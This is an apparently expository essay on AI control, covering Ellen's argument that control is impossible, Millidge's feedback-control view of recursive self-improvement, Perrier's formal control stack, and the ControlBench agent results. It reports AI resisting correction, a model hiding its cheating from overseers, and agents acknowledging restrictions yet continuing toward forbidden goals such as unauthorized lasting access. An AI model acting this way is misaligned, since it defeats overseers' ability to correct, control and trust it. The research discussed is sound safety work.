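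In a toy world of the kind the reader had in mind, machines cannot copy themselves without a part that only one factory makes, and the factory supplies 1,000 a year, only to approved designs. No variant can multiply faster than that, no matter how many of its effects go untracked. Ellen could reply that the machines would eventually find a substitute. They might, but that would be a fact about engineering, and the argument was supposed to establish a logical impossibility.

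The same reader suggested massively redundant safeguards, so that control would be lost only if all of them failed at once. If three safeguards fail independently, each once in a thousand times, all three fail together once in a billion. Ellen replied that redundancy suits aircraft software, where conditions are stable and engineers know what to protect, but that learning machinery keeps changing in ways its original safeguards do not cover. This is a good objection, because a new behaviour that defeats all three safeguards in the same way raises the rate at which they fail together from one in a billion to one in a thousand.

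On another forum's copy of *The Control Problem*, a reader imagined an AI with good values and no rivals. It would see the danger and design a successor with enough error-correcting code that its copies would almost never become corrupted. Ellen's reply made several points:

- Checking the side effects of one circuit takes many more circuits, which have side effects of their own.
- Checking takes time, and an effect can spread beyond reach in the meantime.
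- The AI cannot pause all its internal code to inspect itself, because the inspector is part of that code.

Ellen also thought that the reader greatly overestimated what error-correcting code can do. She is right that such code protects only stored data and can't fix a bad plan. But the reader's proposal does weaken the third step of the argument, because selection needs variants to choose among. Ellen replies that a learning system has to keep changing. Much of the disagreement is about whether a system can keep learning while some of its rules stay fixed, which neither side settled.

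The point about circuits holds only if the AI must track every effect. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady without tracking individual air molecules. An outside overseer can also pause an AI and inspect it from a separate computer. Ellen's scenario has no outside overseer, so even a successful proof would have little bearing on whether people can supervise an agent that runs on their own machines, though it would be a reason never to let AI become self-sufficient.

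### Millidge's argument for steering

Millidge (2025), in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable. Millidge imagines engineers who have never thought of steering a spacecraft in flight. They try to hit Mars by launching at exactly the right angle, but turbulence and uneven thrust make them miss by millions of kilometres. Some then offer proofs that nobody can ever reach another planet, but their reasoning is sound only for a craft that nobody can steer.

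Millidge thinks many pessimists about AI make the same omission. They assume that developers must give an AI exactly the right values before it starts improving itself and can't correct them afterwards. He agrees that such a plan would almost certainly fail. But if the developers measured the AI's values after each round of improvement and corrected any drift, the initial values would not need to be perfect.

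Millidge also thinks an AI has advantages as a plant. Its developers can read all its weights and activations, adjust it in many ways, and pause it between rounds. The controller can be much simpler than the plant, as a thermostat is simpler than the air currents in a house. It can also work from a rough model as long as the system stays close to its target. He suggests that models such as Anthropic's Claude may already be close enough to start.

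The claim about simple controllers is correct, but the thresholds for unknown plants limit how far it applies when many variables interact in unknown ways. Millidge himself says full observability will probably need significant advances in interpretability.

Spacecraft are also easier to correct because their errors grow slowly. If a craft coasted in a straight line for 500 million kilometres, a launch error of a tenth of a degree would put it about 870,000 kilometres off course, and half that at the midpoint. Real trajectories curve, but navigators still have weeks or months to respond. If a fault in a self-improving AI doubled with each round, a late correction would be far harder, which is why Millidge's proposal to pause between rounds matters so much.

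### Testing Millidge's assumptions

Navigators know where Mars is, but Millidge acknowledges that AI developers would need a mathematical definition of their target and of distance from it. Readers of his essay doubted that anyone could supply one. One argued that if developers could measure that distance, they would not need control theory, because they could adjust the weights until the distance was zero. This goes too far, since adjusting weights and measuring the result is a form of feedback. But the reader was right that a controller is no more accurate than its measurements. A strong loop brings the *measured* value to the target, so if a test overstates a model's honesty by ten points, the loop will hold the model's true honesty ten points below the target.

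Millidge sets a weaker requirement for the actuators. A dial labelled "go left" must turn the system left, and turning the dial further must turn the system further. If the dial works backwards, a deviation that would grow at rate p by itself grows at p + k, where k is the strength of the correction, so stronger corrections make it grow faster. Training does not always meet even this requirement. The penalty that taught an OpenAI model to hide its cheating changed what overseers could see of the model (the sensor) instead of its behaviour (the plant).

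If an AI system starts near its target, rough corrections keep it there, so it is still near its target when the next round begins. Millidge describes this argument as almost an induction. Suppose the corrections work only within 10 units of the target and halve any deviation, and each round of self-improvement adds at most 5 units. A system that starts on target then never leaves the safe region. But a single jump of 11 units would take it outside, even from a perfect start. One reader made this objection, pointing out that self-improvement proceeds in finite steps and that an AI's behaviour may change suddenly when it crosses some threshold of capability. Another said that nobody knows the "relevant physics" of self-improvement, or therefore how large the jumps will be.

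An AI, unlike a rocket, might also resist correction. Millidge expects a well-aligned AI to want to stay aligned, and a mostly aligned one to accept being paused. If so, the AI helps most when it needs the least correction. One reader thought that Millidge had misunderstood the pessimists on this point. According to this reader, they fear that the first AI already has the wrong goals, rather than that small errors will grow. In their view, it accepts correction only because it is too weak to gain from resisting, so its behaviour would show no deviation for the controller to correct until it became capable enough to resist. The reader thought this would probably not happen.

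Feedback control fails if an error stays hidden until the controller is too weak to correct it. It could still work against a resisting AI if developers found the wrong goals early, by reading the AI's internal state or by testing it in situations where resistance appeared to benefit it. Millidge shows that an AI's initial goals can be imperfect without leading to disaster, but whether anyone can correct them depends on measurements that developers do not yet have.

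### Perrier's formal approach

Perrier's *Out of Control* (2025) aims to replace such analogies with mathematics. It argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, and proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers at which people can measure and correct an AI system. The layers run from physical hardware through training and outputs to society as a whole. The stack is meant partly to show how controls interfere with each other. For instance, poor training data can undermine a good safety filter on the model's outputs.

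In a worked example that links two of the layers, a correction and random noise change a model's weights at each step. The overseer sees only a safety score, a weighted sum of the weights plus more noise. Perrier estimates the weights from the score with a standard tool, the *Kalman filter*, chooses the next correction with a linear rule, and says the two together are provably optimal.

With more than one weight, this example fails Kalman's rank test. The weights stay put unless something moves them, so A is the identity matrix, and C, CA, CA² and the rest are all the same row. The rank is therefore 1, however many weights there are. If there are two weights and the score is their sum, the overseer cannot see a change that raises one weight by 5 and lowers the other by 5. This hidden change doesn't fade either, so the system is not even detectable. If noise shifts the hidden combination by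 about 1 at each step, it will typically be about 100 from where it started after 10,000 steps, even if the score stays on target throughout. The steady filter in Perrier's equations exists only if the noise pushes the weights along a single direction.

Perrier calls the example a toy model and reports no experiments. More measurements could fix the problem in the example, but a real model has billions of weights, and no safety score is a simple weighted sum of them. To the objection that AI is too complex for control theory, Perrier replies that some methods are designed for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can give useful safety bounds. Approximate models can do this if someone knows how wrong they might be. Perrier lists faithful models of how AI agents behave among future research tasks. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through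 Control Theory Methodologies*, are more cautious about borrowing existing methods. They note that these methods rely on explicit equations, and propose new general definitions of properties such as stability for systems that learn from data.

### Whether agents yield to authority

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, use "controllability" in a sense closer to the everyday one than to Kalman's. They call an AI system controllable if people can reliably stop, override, redirect or restrict it while it runs, and it still works normally when they do not intervene. They argue that alignment is no substitute for this, because a model that usually behaves well may still continue when someone tells it to stop.

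ControlBench tests the idea with 900 risky tasks for AI agents. Each task contains a safety condition and something the agent must not do, such as gaining lasting access to a computer system without permission. An agent fails if it keeps pursuing the forbidden goal. Agents built with the OpenClaw software and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed 63 per cent of the time. Two kinds of add-on safeguard reduced this only to 58 and 59 per cent. On tasks that involved gathering information about an organization's internal systems, the failure rate was at least 90 per cent with or without the safeguards.

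Many of the agents acknowledged the restriction, added a warning or changed their approach, and then continued towards the forbidden goal. A reviewer who read only their cautious language could have thought the safeguards were working.

Li and colleagues generated the tasks with techniques for getting around a model's safety training, so these failure rates do not describe ordinary use. GPT-5.2 is also no longer among the strongest models. The results still show that an agent's acknowledgement of a rule is poor evidence that the agent will follow it.

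Li and colleagues propose a separate layer of software that would check every tool call, remember which restrictions are in force, and stop the agent if necessary. Unlike the argument that control is impossible, this proposal is easy to test, but it is still "a design target, not a completed implementation". A fair test would run the same 900 tasks through this layer, along with ordinary tasks to show how much useful work it blocks.
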